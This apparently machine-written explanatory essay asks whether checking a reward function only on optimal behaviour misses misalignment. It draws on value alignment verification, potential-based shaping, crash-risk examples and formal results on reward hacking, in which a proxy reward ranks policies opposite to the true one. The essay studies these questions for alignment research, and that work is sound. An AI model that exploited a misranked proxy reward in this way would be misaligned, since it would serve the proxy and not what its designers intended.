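# Does checking a reward function only on optimal or high-return behaviour give an incomplete picture of its alignment?

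## What does it mean for a reward function to be aligned?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. The reward function is the rule that turns events into reward. People write this rule by hand or fit it to data, and the agent's behaviour depends heavily on whether the rule expresses what they wanted. Researchers call a reward function aligned when it does, but they disagree about how much alignment should require. It may be enough that the behaviour earning the most reward is also the behaviour a person considers best, or the reward function may also have to rank mediocre, bad and dangerous behaviour correctly.

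### Reward, return and policy

Suppose a self-driving car has to take a passenger home across a town of square blocks. At every moment the car is in some *state*, which in this example is the junction where it stands. It takes an *action*, such as driving one block north or waiting for a minute, which leads to a new state and a reward. The reward here is −1 for every minute until arrival. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Because of traffic and chance, the same policy can produce a different trajectory each day. A *trajectory distribution* gives the probability of each possible trajectory.

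The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Even a γ close to 1 can greatly reduce the weight of later rewards. Brad Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a driving program that acts every tenth of a second. With γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead keeps only a tenth of its value. Changing γ can also change which behaviour ranks best, so strictly speaking, people assess a reward function together with its discount factor.

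An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories it might produce. With a reward of −1 per minute and no discounting, the return is minus the journey time in minutes, so an optimal policy has the shortest average journey time.

The *true reward* is the reward function that would express what the person wants. Designers seldom have it in a form they can use. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox et al., 2023) describes the common case where the true measure of a task gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Agents learn poorly from such rare signals, so experts replace it with a denser reward function and adjust that by trial and error. In other applications, such as driving and language models, nobody can write down the true reward. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*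 (Wang, Ou et al.) points out that developers then build a surrogate from rules of thumb, demonstrations or people's stated preferences. The function that designers actually write or learn is called the *proxy reward*, and the question is whether this function is aligned.

### Two definitions of alignment

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) defines alignment through optimal policies. Its aim is a short "driver's test" for a robot that has already learned how to behave. It calls a policy exactly value-aligned if, from every state, the policy achieves the highest return that the person's reward function allows. A self-driving car, for example, must do the best it can even from junctions where a good driver would never have ended up.

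They then extend the definition from policies to reward functions. A rational robot takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward function R′. Such a robot is aligned with a person whose reward function is R whenever every policy optimal under R′ is also optimal under R, written OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R). This is *optimal-policy alignment*. The reverse need not hold, so if two routes home are equally quick, a proxy under which only the northern route is optimal still qualifies.

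*Preference-order alignment* is a stricter requirement. A reward function ranks all trajectories by their returns and all trajectory distributions by their expected returns. Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned when it ranks distributions of outcomes as the person does. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same idea and treats alignment as the degree to which the reward function preserves the person's preferences.

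Later work has kept this usage. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a human-aligned reward function as one that "faithfully reflects intended preferences over trajectories". In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) call a reward function human-aligned if, in every pair of trajectories that a person has compared, the one the person chose has the higher return. This definition can be checked, but it covers only the pairs in the data.

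The two definitions rest on different ideas of what a task is. Littman, Precup, Singh and their co-authors (2021) distinguish tasks defined by a set of acceptable behaviours from those defined by an ordering over behaviours or trajectories. Optimal-policy alignment fits the first kind, where it does not matter how unacceptable behaviours compare with each other. They also proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can capture, meaning one that depends only on the present step and not on the history. For those tasks, even a careful designer cannot achieve perfect alignment unless the states record more of the past.

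Preference-order alignment implies optimal-policy alignment. If the proxy and the true reward rank policies in the same order, a policy that is optimal under the proxy is also optimal under the true reward. If another policy beat it under the true reward, that policy would also beat it under the proxy, so the first policy would not be optimal under the proxy.

A reward function can agree with a person about the optimal behaviour and still disagree about how to order the rest, as shown by a driving example that Muslimani and colleagues take from Knox and James MacGlashan. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A gamble, meaning a trajectory distribution with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore gives the order safe drive, gamble, parked, crash. A person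 would probably rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing, which gives the order safe drive, parked, gamble, crash. Both orders put the safe drive first, so the optimal choice is the same as long as the safe drive is available. They also agree on five of the six possible pairs, but they disagree on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, and that comparison determines whether the car should take a serious risk.

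### Three checks that are easy to confuse

Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different reward functions can have the same optimal policy, and nobody can tell them apart by watching that policy. So when someone says they have checked a reward function against good behaviour, it is important to know what they mean.

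Calling a reward function aligned may mean only that a good demonstration gets the highest return. Brown and colleagues note that a reward function equal to zero everywhere meets this weak requirement for any demonstration, since every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. An agent with this reward function could do anything. Optimal-policy alignment excludes this reward function because it does not allow bad behaviour to tie with the best. Preference-order alignment also requires all behaviour below the best to be ranked correctly.

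Three versions of the driving reward pull these checks apart. The person's order is safe drive, parked, gamble, crash.

| Return of safe drive / parked / crash | Expected return of the gamble | Does the safe drive get the highest return? | Does it get the highest return alone? | Is the rest in the person's order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | Yes, in a tie | No | No |
| 10 / 0 / −50 | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
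| 10 / 0 / −100 | −1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any return below −90 for the crash would correct the order, because the gamble would then fall below zero. But someone who checks only that an expert's drive gets the top return can't tell the three rows apart, and someone who also checks for ties at the top still can't tell the last two apart.

### When different numbers are harmless

Two reward functions can differ in many ways and still produce the same ranking, so comparing them number by number would be too strict. Dividing every reward in the driving example by ten gives returns of 1, 0 and −5 and an expected return of 0.4 for the gamble, in the same order as before. Multiplying every reward by any positive constant also preserves the ranking.

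In a task that never ends, adding a constant β to every reward adds β/(1 − γ) to every return, so the order of the returns does not change. The order may change if trajectories can differ in length. In one of Knox's examples, an agent on a grid should reach a goal quickly, and it receives a reward of 0 for each move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. Adding 1 to every reward changes these to 1 and 0. Without discounting, the agent can then collect reward for ever by stepping away from the goal and back again, so it has no reason to arrive.

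A less obvious harmless change is *potential-based shaping*, which designers use to give an agent more frequent hints. They choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state s, and replace the reward r for moving from s to s′ by

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. These terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues show that in a never-ending task the expected return therefore drops by the average potential of the starting state, which is the same for all trajectory distributions with the same distribution of starting states.

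The same happens on the way home if the potential at home is zero. Say the passenger lives four blocks away, a block takes a minute, there is no discounting, and the potential is minus the number of blocks still to go. Compare a car that waits three minutes and then drives straight home with a car that first drives two blocks the wrong way:

- Plain reward, −1 per minute: the waiting car gets −7 and the straying car −8.
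- Shaped reward, 0 per block towards home, −1 per minute of waiting, −2 per block away from home: the waiting car gets −3 and the straying car −4.

Both returns have risen by four and their order is the same. Changing the reward for a block in the wrong direction from −2 to −1 gives Knox's grid reward again. The waiting car still gets −3 but the straying car now gets −2, so the slower trip ranks higher. Driving straight home is still optimal, but Knox lists this reward function as misaligned because its return counts wrong moves when the task was to save time.

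Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of trajectories only when they start from the same place. For example, under the plain reward a direct trip of two blocks gets −2 and one of four blocks gets −4, but under the shaped reward both get 0. Muslimani and colleagues prove that whenever two trajectory distributions start differently, some choice of potential reverses their order.

Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* exactly which changes to a reward function are harmless for policies. In a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by a combination of positive rescaling, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The last of these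 can still change how single trajectories are ranked. Suppose a traffic light is equally likely to be green or red whatever the car does. Adding a bonus of 1 for green and a penalty of 1 for red changes no policy's expected return, but it ranks a run that meets a green light above an otherwise identical run that meets a red one.

The three operations above belong to a much larger family of changes that need only preserve the set of optimal policies. Starting from any reward function, a designer can lower the reward for each non-optimal action by a different, arbitrarily large amount without changing which policies are optimal. These changes affect only the rewards for non-optimal behaviour, and the dispute is over whether they matter.

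### The claim

In a 2024 University of Alberta research poster, *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor asked how the quality of trajectories affects measured alignment. The same year, in *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues objected to the habit of judging reward functions mainly by training performance, which may not reflect alignment.

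Muslimani and colleagues (2025) apply the objection to how alignment is defined, and specifically criticize Brown and co-authors. They argue that defining alignment by optimal policies can be limiting, "particularly in online RL where one cares about the agent's lifetime performance". In online reinforcement learning (RL), the agent learns while it is in use. A car that learns in real traffic, for example, carries passengers while its policies are not yet optimal. Two reward functions with the same optimal policy may rank those intermediate policies differently. Muslimani and colleagues propose their own measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, partly because it detects such differences.

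In their survey of related work, Muslimani and co-authors say that defining alignment by optimal behaviour "can be limiting", which is a weaker claim than calling the definition wrong. Brown and co-authors wanted to examine an agent that has finished learning, and for such an agent, a guarantee of optimal behaviour from every state covers most of what a user could ask. Separate evidence is also needed to show that ranking intermediate policies wrongly makes the agent perform worse in use. Muslimani and co-authors' user study, in which practitioners chose between reward functions with and without the coefficient, does not compare the two definitions.

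## What does a test on optimal behaviour check, and what does it leave out?

Brown and colleagues want their "driver's test" to use as few questions as possible. The tester sets limits in advance on how often a misaligned robot may pass and how often an aligned robot may fail.

The test also has to allow for robots that are nearly as good as possible. Write V\*(s) for the highest expected return that the person's reward function R allows from state s, and V^π(s) for the expected return, again under R, of the robot's policy π from the same state. The policy is *ε-value-aligned* if

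V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

The difference on the left is the *regret*, the true return the person loses because the robot follows π instead of the best policy. With a reward of −1 per minute and ε = 2, a car qualifies if its average journey from every junction is at most two minutes longer than the shortest possible. Setting ε to zero gives exact alignment.

This standard is demanding because it applies to every state. A car that drives perfectly from 999 junctions and loses three minutes from the thousandth does not meet it. But the definition depends only on what the robot's own policy achieves. If the robot takes neither of two bad routes, the result is the same whichever of them has the higher return under its reward function.

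### From behaviour to reward

Checking the definition directly would mean running the robot from every state. Brown and colleagues avoid this with two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the robot is rational, which lets the tester examine its reward function R′ instead of its driving. The assumption fails for a robot that stopped learning too early, which may have a perfect reward function and still drive badly.

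They also assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. A feature is a number that describes a state, such as the car's speed or its distance from the kerb. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s, then the person's reward function is R(s) = w·φ(s) and the robot's is R′(s) = w′·φ(s), so they differ only in the weights w and w′. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the linear form is not restrictive, because a feature can be a non-linear function of the state. Sharing the features is a stronger condition, because if the robot's reward depends on the colour of other cars and φ doesn't include colour, no choice of w′ gives the robot's reward function.

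With linear rewards, a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of its *expected feature counts*, with the same weights as the reward. These counts are how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later amounts discounted. Any comparison between two ways of behaving is therefore an inequality in the weights.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells. The top row has the goal on the left, a grey cell in the middle and a white cell on the right, and the three cells below are white. From the top right, an agent can go straight through the grey cell or make a detour along the bottom row. The optimal policy makes the detour. Call the reward for a white cell w₀ and for a grey cell w₁, leave out discounting, and count only the cells between the start and the goal. The straight route has a return of w₁ and the detour 3w₀, so the detour is optimal only if

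3w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0.

From the bottom left, the agent should step directly up to the goal. Stepping away and back first would add two white cells to its path, which gives −2w₀ ≥ 0, so white cells cannot have a positive reward. All the other choices in the grid follow from these two inequalities. For instance, leaving the grey cell must be better than standing still on it, and this already holds if the penalty for a grey cell is at least three times the penalty for a white one.

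Each inequality allows the weights on one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the allowed side is a *half-space*. The region where all the half-spaces overlap is the *consistent reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the given policy is optimal. Ng and Russell characterised this set in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

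### Why consistency is too weak

Every policy is optimal under the all-zero reward function, so this function belongs to every consistent reward set. In the grid, it turns both inequalities into 0 ≥ 0.

Ties can also cause smaller losses. Suppose a person has weights (−1, −4) for white and grey, and a robot has weights (−1, −3). For the robot, the straight route and the detour both have a return of −3, so it may take either. Each time it goes straight, the person gets −4 instead of −3. The robot's weights are still in the consistent reward set, on its edge. Brown and Niekum made an exception only for reward functions that are constant over all states, which this one is not.

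Brown and colleagues replace the consistent reward set with the *aligned reward set*, which contains the reward functions that meet optimal-policy alignment. In practice they change "at least as good" to "strictly better". For each state s, they take an optimal action a and a non-optimal action b and compute

δ = μ(s, a) − μ(s, b),

where μ(s, a) is the vector of expected feature counts if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the person's optimal policy. The vector μ(s, b) describes one mistake followed by perfect driving. The robot passes if δ·w′ > 0 for every such comparison. Stacking the vectors δ as the rows of a matrix Δ shortens the test to Δw′ > 0.

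This test is exact when each state has a single best action. If every row is positive, any single departure from the person's policy loses return under R′. Combining departures can't avoid this loss, so the person's policy is the only optimal one. If any row is zero or negative, some departure is at least as good under R′, so a rational robot might make it.

In the grid, after dividing the second inequality by two, the rows of Δ are (3, −1) and (−1, 0). The person's weights (−1, −4) give 1 and 1, so they pass. The tied weights (−1, −3) give 0 and 1, so they fail, as do the all-zero weights. A larger environment produces a row for each pair of a best and a worse action in each state, but most rows follow from the others. The tester can remove those rows using linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear inequalities, which makes a short test possible.

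### Questions for the robot

A robot that reveals its weights is the easiest to test, because the tester needs only one query and then multiplies Δ by the answer. If the robot reports only the rewards of individual states, the tester asks about enough states to solve for the weights. In the grid, one white cell and one grey cell are enough.

Values can also be used, with an extra step. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting that discounted value from the state's value gives the reward. If the value is −7 at one junction on a car's route and −6 at the next, with no discounting, the reward between them is −1.

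In other cases, a robot may only be able to report which of two trajectories it prefers. Each answer shows which side of a boundary the robot's weights lie on. If the tester picks two trajectories whose feature counts differ by a row of Δ, the answer shows whether the weights satisfy that row's constraint, without revealing any numbers.

Brown and colleagues show this on a small island map from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of test environments. A robot has to reach a goal without entering the water. The cells have three features: goal, land and water. Two preference queries are enough. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than walk over more land, and the other that it would rather cross land than water.

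*AI Safety Gridworlds* originally used the island to study whether a robot can stay safe while it is still learning. The robot is not waterproof, and many standard learning methods explore by taking random actions, which can carry it into the water. The two preference queries check the reward function of a robot that already acts optimally by that function. A robot whose reward function passes both can still end up in the water while exploring at random.

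A robot is hardest to test when it shows only its actions. In the six-cell grid, a robot with weights (−1, −2) goes straight through the grey cell from the top right, where the person would take the detour. From the bottom right it moves left, as the person would, so a tester who asks only about that cell won't detect the error. Even at the top right, a robot whose weights make the two routes equally good may take the detour during the test and cross the grey cell later.

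Brown and colleagues therefore treat tests based on actions as heuristics, and try three ways of choosing the states in which to check the robot's action. One picks *critical states*, where the best action is much better than the average action. Another uses the states that produced the rows of Δ.

The last uses an algorithm that Brown and Niekum designed for teaching. It lists which half-spaces each possible demonstration would reveal, then repeatedly adds the demonstration that reveals the most new ones. An older method by Cakmak and Lopes instead measured the remaining volume of possible weights. That method stops too early when a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state. The two resulting inequalities combine into an equation, so the remaining weights have no volume, even though infinitely many different reward functions may be left.

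### Results

In the gridworld experiments, the tests based on weights and on trajectory preferences classified every robot correctly, while the action heuristics did worse. The perfect scores are not very surprising, because the robots were rational and shared the person's features, and the half-space test is designed to be exact under those conditions. The scores confirm that the shortened test keeps the necessary rows. They don't show whether a robot's reward function ranks bad behaviour correctly, because a robot counted as aligned if its optimal behaviour was right.

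Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, reimplemented the method and reported high accuracy with few errors of either kind. They also tested robots with more actions and rewards that were not linear in the features. Their findings make it less likely that the original results depended on the original code or one kind of grid, but the replication used the same definition of alignment as the original.

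The driving experiment is closer to a real application because a passenger can't give the tester a weight vector. The tester has to build the questions from the person's preferences between pairs of simulated drives. Brown and colleagues collected 100 preferences using a method from *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019). Earlier methods chose the question whose answer the robot was least able to predict, which often meant comparing two drives that a person could hardly tell apart. The 2019 method chooses questions whose answers are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to give. Brown and colleagues reduced the 100 preferences to a test of six questions, which had perfect accuracy when a known reward function supplied the person's answers.

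A pilot version using labels from real people reached 72% accuracy. This is the most relevant figure for anyone who wants to use the test, and it is much less reassuring than the others. It also does not show whether the errors were mostly good robots failing the test or bad robots passing it, and the second kind is worse for the passenger.

A test made of strict inequalities is sensitive to wrong labels. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses the same geometry to learn a reward function, with each batch of human preferences cutting away part of the space of possible weights. The person's own reward function always remains in that space if all the preferences are true, but a single false one can remove it. In a six-question test, a false label can likewise make a perfectly aligned robot fail. If each label independently had a 95% chance of being right, all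 six would be right only about 74% of the time. The pilot may have lost accuracy for other reasons, but this problem would remain even with better questions.

### Bad behaviour that the test covers

This method checks a reward function on mistakes as well as on optimal demonstrations. Each row of Δ compares the best action with a worse one, and a reward function fails the test if it makes any of the worse actions as attractive as the best one.

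The rows also come from every state, including states that an optimal agent would never enter. If a car is facing oncoming traffic, the test still requires the best way out to have a higher return than any other manoeuvre. A recording of expert drives might contain no such situation. The driving test goes further, because its questions can compare two drives that are both suboptimal.

However, a half-space test covers every state in the tester's model and nothing outside it. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, object that value alignment verification cannot verify performance in novel situations. They describe a car that has only encountered dogs accompanied by people. Two reward functions fit its data, one that favours stopping for pedestrians with dogs and one that favours stopping for pedestrians or dogs. Under the first, the car may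 not stop for a dog on its own. A half-space test would have the same problem if the tester's model of the town contained no unaccompanied dogs. Brown and colleagues partly answer this objection with a theorem on tests in two specially designed environments.

Mahmud and colleagues also point out that the method detects a misaligned reward function but cannot repair it. A driving test for people has the same limitation and is still useful.

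### The missing comparison

In an example task with one state, the car chooses one of three actions and the task ends. It can take the passenger home (a), drop them at the next corner (b), or hit a wall (c). Each action has a feature that is 1 if the car takes that action and 0 otherwise, so the weights are the rewards of the three actions. The person's rewards are (10, 5, −50).

Action a is the best, so the test has two rows. The row (1, −1, 0) compares a with b, and the row (1, 0, −1) compares a with c. The robot could have the rewards (10, −50, 5), with the last two swapped.

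| Comparison | Difference under the person's rewards | Difference under the robot's rewards | Part of the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home minus corner | 5 | 60 | Yes |
| Home minus wall | 60 | 5 | Yes |
| Corner minus wall | 55 | −55 | No |

Both rows of the test are positive for the robot, so it passes, as would a robot with the person's own rewards. Yet under its reward function, hitting a wall is 55 points better than dropping the passenger at the corner. The test result is still correct by the definition of optimal-policy alignment, because a rational robot that can take the passenger home will do so with either set of rewards.

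The number of missing comparisons grows quickly with the number of actions. If one of n actions is best, the test covers only the n − 1 pairs that include it, out of n(n − 1)/2. For ten actions, that is 9 pairs out of 45.

The example is also a worst case, because no two actions share a feature. When behaviours do share features, passing the test can also settle comparisons that the test does not include. If the difference in feature counts between two bad trajectories is a sum of rows of Δ with non-negative weights, at least one of them positive, then every reward function that passes ranks the two trajectories as the person does. In the three-action task, corner minus wall is (0, 1, −1), which is the second row minus the first. Because the first row has a negative weight, a reward function can pass the test and still rank corner and wall differently from the person.

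Brown and Niekum's grid contains both cases. Suppose one robot crosses the grey cell and another also lingers there for an extra step. The difference in their feature counts is (0, −1), which equals the row (3, −1) plus three times the row (−1, 0). Every reward function that passes the test therefore ranks lingering lower, although neither robot takes the best route.

The weights (−1, −4) and (−1, −100) both pass the test and have the same optimal policy, but they differ on whether crossing the grey cell ranks above a slow detour that wastes two steps on white cells. With (−1, −4), crossing has a return of −4 and the slow detour −5, so crossing ranks higher. With (−1, −100), crossing has a return of −100 and the slow detour still has −5, so the detour ranks higher. The first weights may be right if the grey cell is a muddy patch, and the second if it is a cliff edge. The test only establishes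 that the penalty for grey is more than three times the penalty for white.

The choice of rows causes this gap, often even when the tester has enough information to avoid it. A tester who has obtained the robot's weights, or worked them out from rewards or values, knows its whole reward function and can compare any two trajectories without needing anything more from the robot. In the three-action task, adding the row (0, 1, −1) would catch the swapped rewards. Muslimani and colleagues' 2026 definition of a human-aligned reward function includes such a row whenever the person has compared the two bad outcomes.

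In their 2025 comparison of methods, Muslimani and colleagues say that the test of Brown and colleagues needs the true reward function, gives only a yes-or-no answer, and is unsuitable for online reinforcement learning. The first point is right about the gridworld tests, but the driving test needs only a person's preferences. The second is right about each test, though a tester can choose how much regret to tolerate. The third is their objection about agents that learn while in use, and it follows more from the definition of alignment than from the questions. Such an agent may, for example, have to choose between the corner and the wall before it has discovered the way home.

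## How can two reward functions agree on the best behaviour and disagree on the rest?

In the three-action task, the robot's reward function ranked two bad outcomes in the wrong order. The driving example of Muslimani and colleagues shows that a reward function can also rank every individual outcome correctly and still misrank risky behaviour. A person would agree with the order of the safe drive (10), the parked car (0) and the crash (−50). The only mistake is that the gamble, with its 10% crash risk and expected return of 4, ranks above staying parked. The error must therefore be in the distances between the three returns.

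### The break-even crash risk

Muslimani and colleagues stop at this misranked pair, which gives a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of about 0.67. They do not calculate how much crash risk the reward function tolerates, but this follows from their numbers. If a drive ends in a crash with probability q and safely otherwise, its expected return is

10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q.

This equals the parked car's return of 0 when q = 1/6. The reward function therefore ranks a drive above staying parked whenever the crash risk is below about 16.7%.

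Knox and four co-authors use the same kind of calculation to examine reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They pick a safe default and a risky alternative that can end well or badly, find the probability of a bad outcome at which the two have equal expected returns, and compare it with the risk that people would accept. For driving, they convert the result into kilometres per collision, assuming each crash happens halfway through a trip. A break-even risk of one in six means five safe trips for every crash, or 55 km per crash if each trip is 10 km long.

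A larger crash penalty lowers the break-even risk. If a crash has a return of −C, the break-even risk is 10/(10 + C). It falls to 10%, the risk of the gamble, when the crash return is −90. The table shows the results for five penalties. The safe drive always has a return of 10, and the parked car always has a return of 0.

| Return of a crash | Break-even crash risk | Expected return at 10% risk | Expected return at 1% risk |
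|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1 in 6 | 4 | 9.4 |
| −90 | 1 in 10 | 0 | 9 |
| −100 | 1 in 11 | −1 | 8.9 |
| −990 | 1 in 100 | −90 | 0 |
| −9,990 | 1 in 1,000 | −990 | −90 |

The safe drive is the best trajectory in every row. A crash return of −100 corrects the order for the 10% gamble, but a drive with a 9% crash risk still ranks just above staying parked. Too large a penalty would make the reward function rank staying parked above ordinary careful driving, even though people accept a small risk whenever they drive.

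The designer could also leave the penalty alone and raise the return for staying parked from 0 to 5. This would give the order the person wants: safe drive (10), parked (5), gamble (4), crash (−50). Whether parking ranks above the gamble depends on where its return falls between those of the crash and the safe drive.

### Order and spacing

To see this, rescale the returns so that a crash is 0 and a safe drive is 1. The gamble is then always at 0.9, because it is a safe drive nine times out of ten. The parked car is at 50/60, or about 0.83, in the original example. The safe drive is the best option as long as the parked car is below 1, which leaves three possible orders, apart from ties:

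- Parked car between 0.9 and 1: safe drive, parked, gamble, crash. This is the person's order.
- Parked car between 0 and 0.9: safe drive, gamble, parked, crash.
- Parked car below 0: safe drive, gamble, crash, parked.

There are six ways to order the three options below the safe drive. Three of those orders are impossible because they rank a certain crash above a 10% chance of one. Expected returns therefore partly constrain the lower part of the ranking, but they don't determine the attitude to risk.

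Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much the optimal policies leave open when a task has many steps. Their result amounts to a recipe for building every reward function with a given set of optimal policies in a fixed environment. First choose any number Ψ(s) for each state s. Then choose the rewards so that, for each action in s,

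average reward + γ × average Ψ of the next state

equals Ψ(s) if the action is optimal and is smaller than Ψ(s) if it is not. The size of the shortfall is free, so one mistake can cost 1 and another 1,000.

They also compare how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward function. A ranking of single trajectories gives only their order, which may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. Preferences between trajectory distributions also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps in return. Enough of these preferences determine the reward function up to a form of potential-based shaping, positive rescaling, and changes to the rewards for events that can never happen. In the driving example, a person's ranking of the three trajectories fits every row of the table, but their choices between gambles with different crash risks would narrow it down to one row.

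Simple choices between two trajectories can also reveal the spacing between returns, if people choose wrongly more often when the returns are close together. Many methods assume this and use the frequency of each choice to infer how far apart the returns are. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that this works for language models. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The frequencies are nearly the same, although the second improvement matters far more.

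Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model using only choices between answers to the same prompt. In their example, one model corrects a serious medical error, an improvement worth 100. Another model improves two other answers by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is much better overall.

They also collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to replace one answer with a better one. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of this advantage was expected, because the first model trained on the same kind of judgment it had to predict. But the gap should have been small if choices had already captured the strength of people's preferences.

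### What agreement on every policy requires

It may seem reasonable to ask for a proxy that never ranks two policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study how demanding this is. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

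J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are *unhackable* if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Ties don't count as disagreements, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same return even if the true reward function gives them different returns. The definition applies to a particular environment and set of policies.

In their example, a robot chooses which rooms of a house to clean. Each room has a value, and the return is the total value of the cleaned rooms. The table shows their four pairs of true and proxy values, with an added column for optimal-policy alignment.

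| True value of attic / bedroom / kitchen | Proxy value | Optimal-policy alignment? | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 0 | No | No |
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | No | Yes |
| 1 / 1.5 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 / 1.5 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, cleaning the whole house is best under both reward functions. But the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 to 1, while cleaning only the kitchen is worth more under the true values, by 3 to 2.5. In the first row, the proxy never reverses a pair, but it gives the kitchen no value, so a robot that leaves the kitchen dirty can still be optimal under the proxy. A proxy can therefore pass either of these checks and fail the other.

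The last column assumes that the robot either cleans a room or does not. If it can decide at random, the third row becomes hackable. Suppose the robot always cleans the attic and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom. Its expected return is 1.5 under the proxy and 1.75 under the true reward function. Cleaning only the kitchen gives 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward function, so the two reward functions now rank these behaviours in opposite orders.

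Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or at least one is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected return. Reward functions that never reverse a pair are called unhackable, and the result applies to the set of all policies, including random ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also notes that reward functions with identical rankings can differ only in harmless ways, such as positive rescaling. A useful proxy that never reverses a pair is therefore equivalent to the true reward function.

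The proof is short if policies may also depend on the past. Suppose one policy is best under both reward functions and another is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. For any other policy, there are values α and β such that it has the same return as the mixture with λ = α under the first reward function and the mixture with λ = β under the second. If α and β differ, a mixture with λ halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward function and worse under the other. Unhackable reward functions must therefore have α = β for every policy, which makes their rankings identical.

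The driving example follows the same pattern. The safe drive is best, the crash is worst, and the gamble is a mixture with λ = 0.9. Under the reward function, staying parked is worth the same as a mixture with λ = 5/6. For a person who would rather park than accept a 10% crash risk, the matching λ is above 0.9. The gamble's λ lies between these two values, so the gamble ranks above parking under the reward function, while the person prefers to park.

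Policies that depend only on the current state need a different proof, because tossing a coin once to decide which way to walk down a hallway is not the same as tossing it at every step. Skalse and colleagues use the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the action probabilities can all vary a little, these frequencies can change in every direction that the environment allows. Unless the two reward functions agree on all these directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the slopes of the two returns, and shows that it also holds for errors in an agent's model of its environment.

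### Why the set of policies matters

Skalse and colleagues show that a designer cannot avoid the theorem by considering only good policies, because it still applies to the set of policies whose return is within a fixed distance ε of the best, however small ε is.

Suppose a crash has a true return of −100 but a proxy return of −50. One policy drives every day with a 1% crash risk. Another never crashes but leaves the car parked on 8% of days. Their expected returns under the proxy are 9.4 and 9.2, both within 1 of the best. Under the true reward function, the order reverses, with 8.9 for the first policy and 9.2 for the second. The wrong penalty therefore also affects the ranking of very good policies, although choosing the wrong one here lowers the true expected return by only 0.3.

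The theorem also applies to almost deterministic policies, such as those of an agent that occasionally explores at random. It does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the set of all fully deterministic policies in a finite environment. For these sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently.

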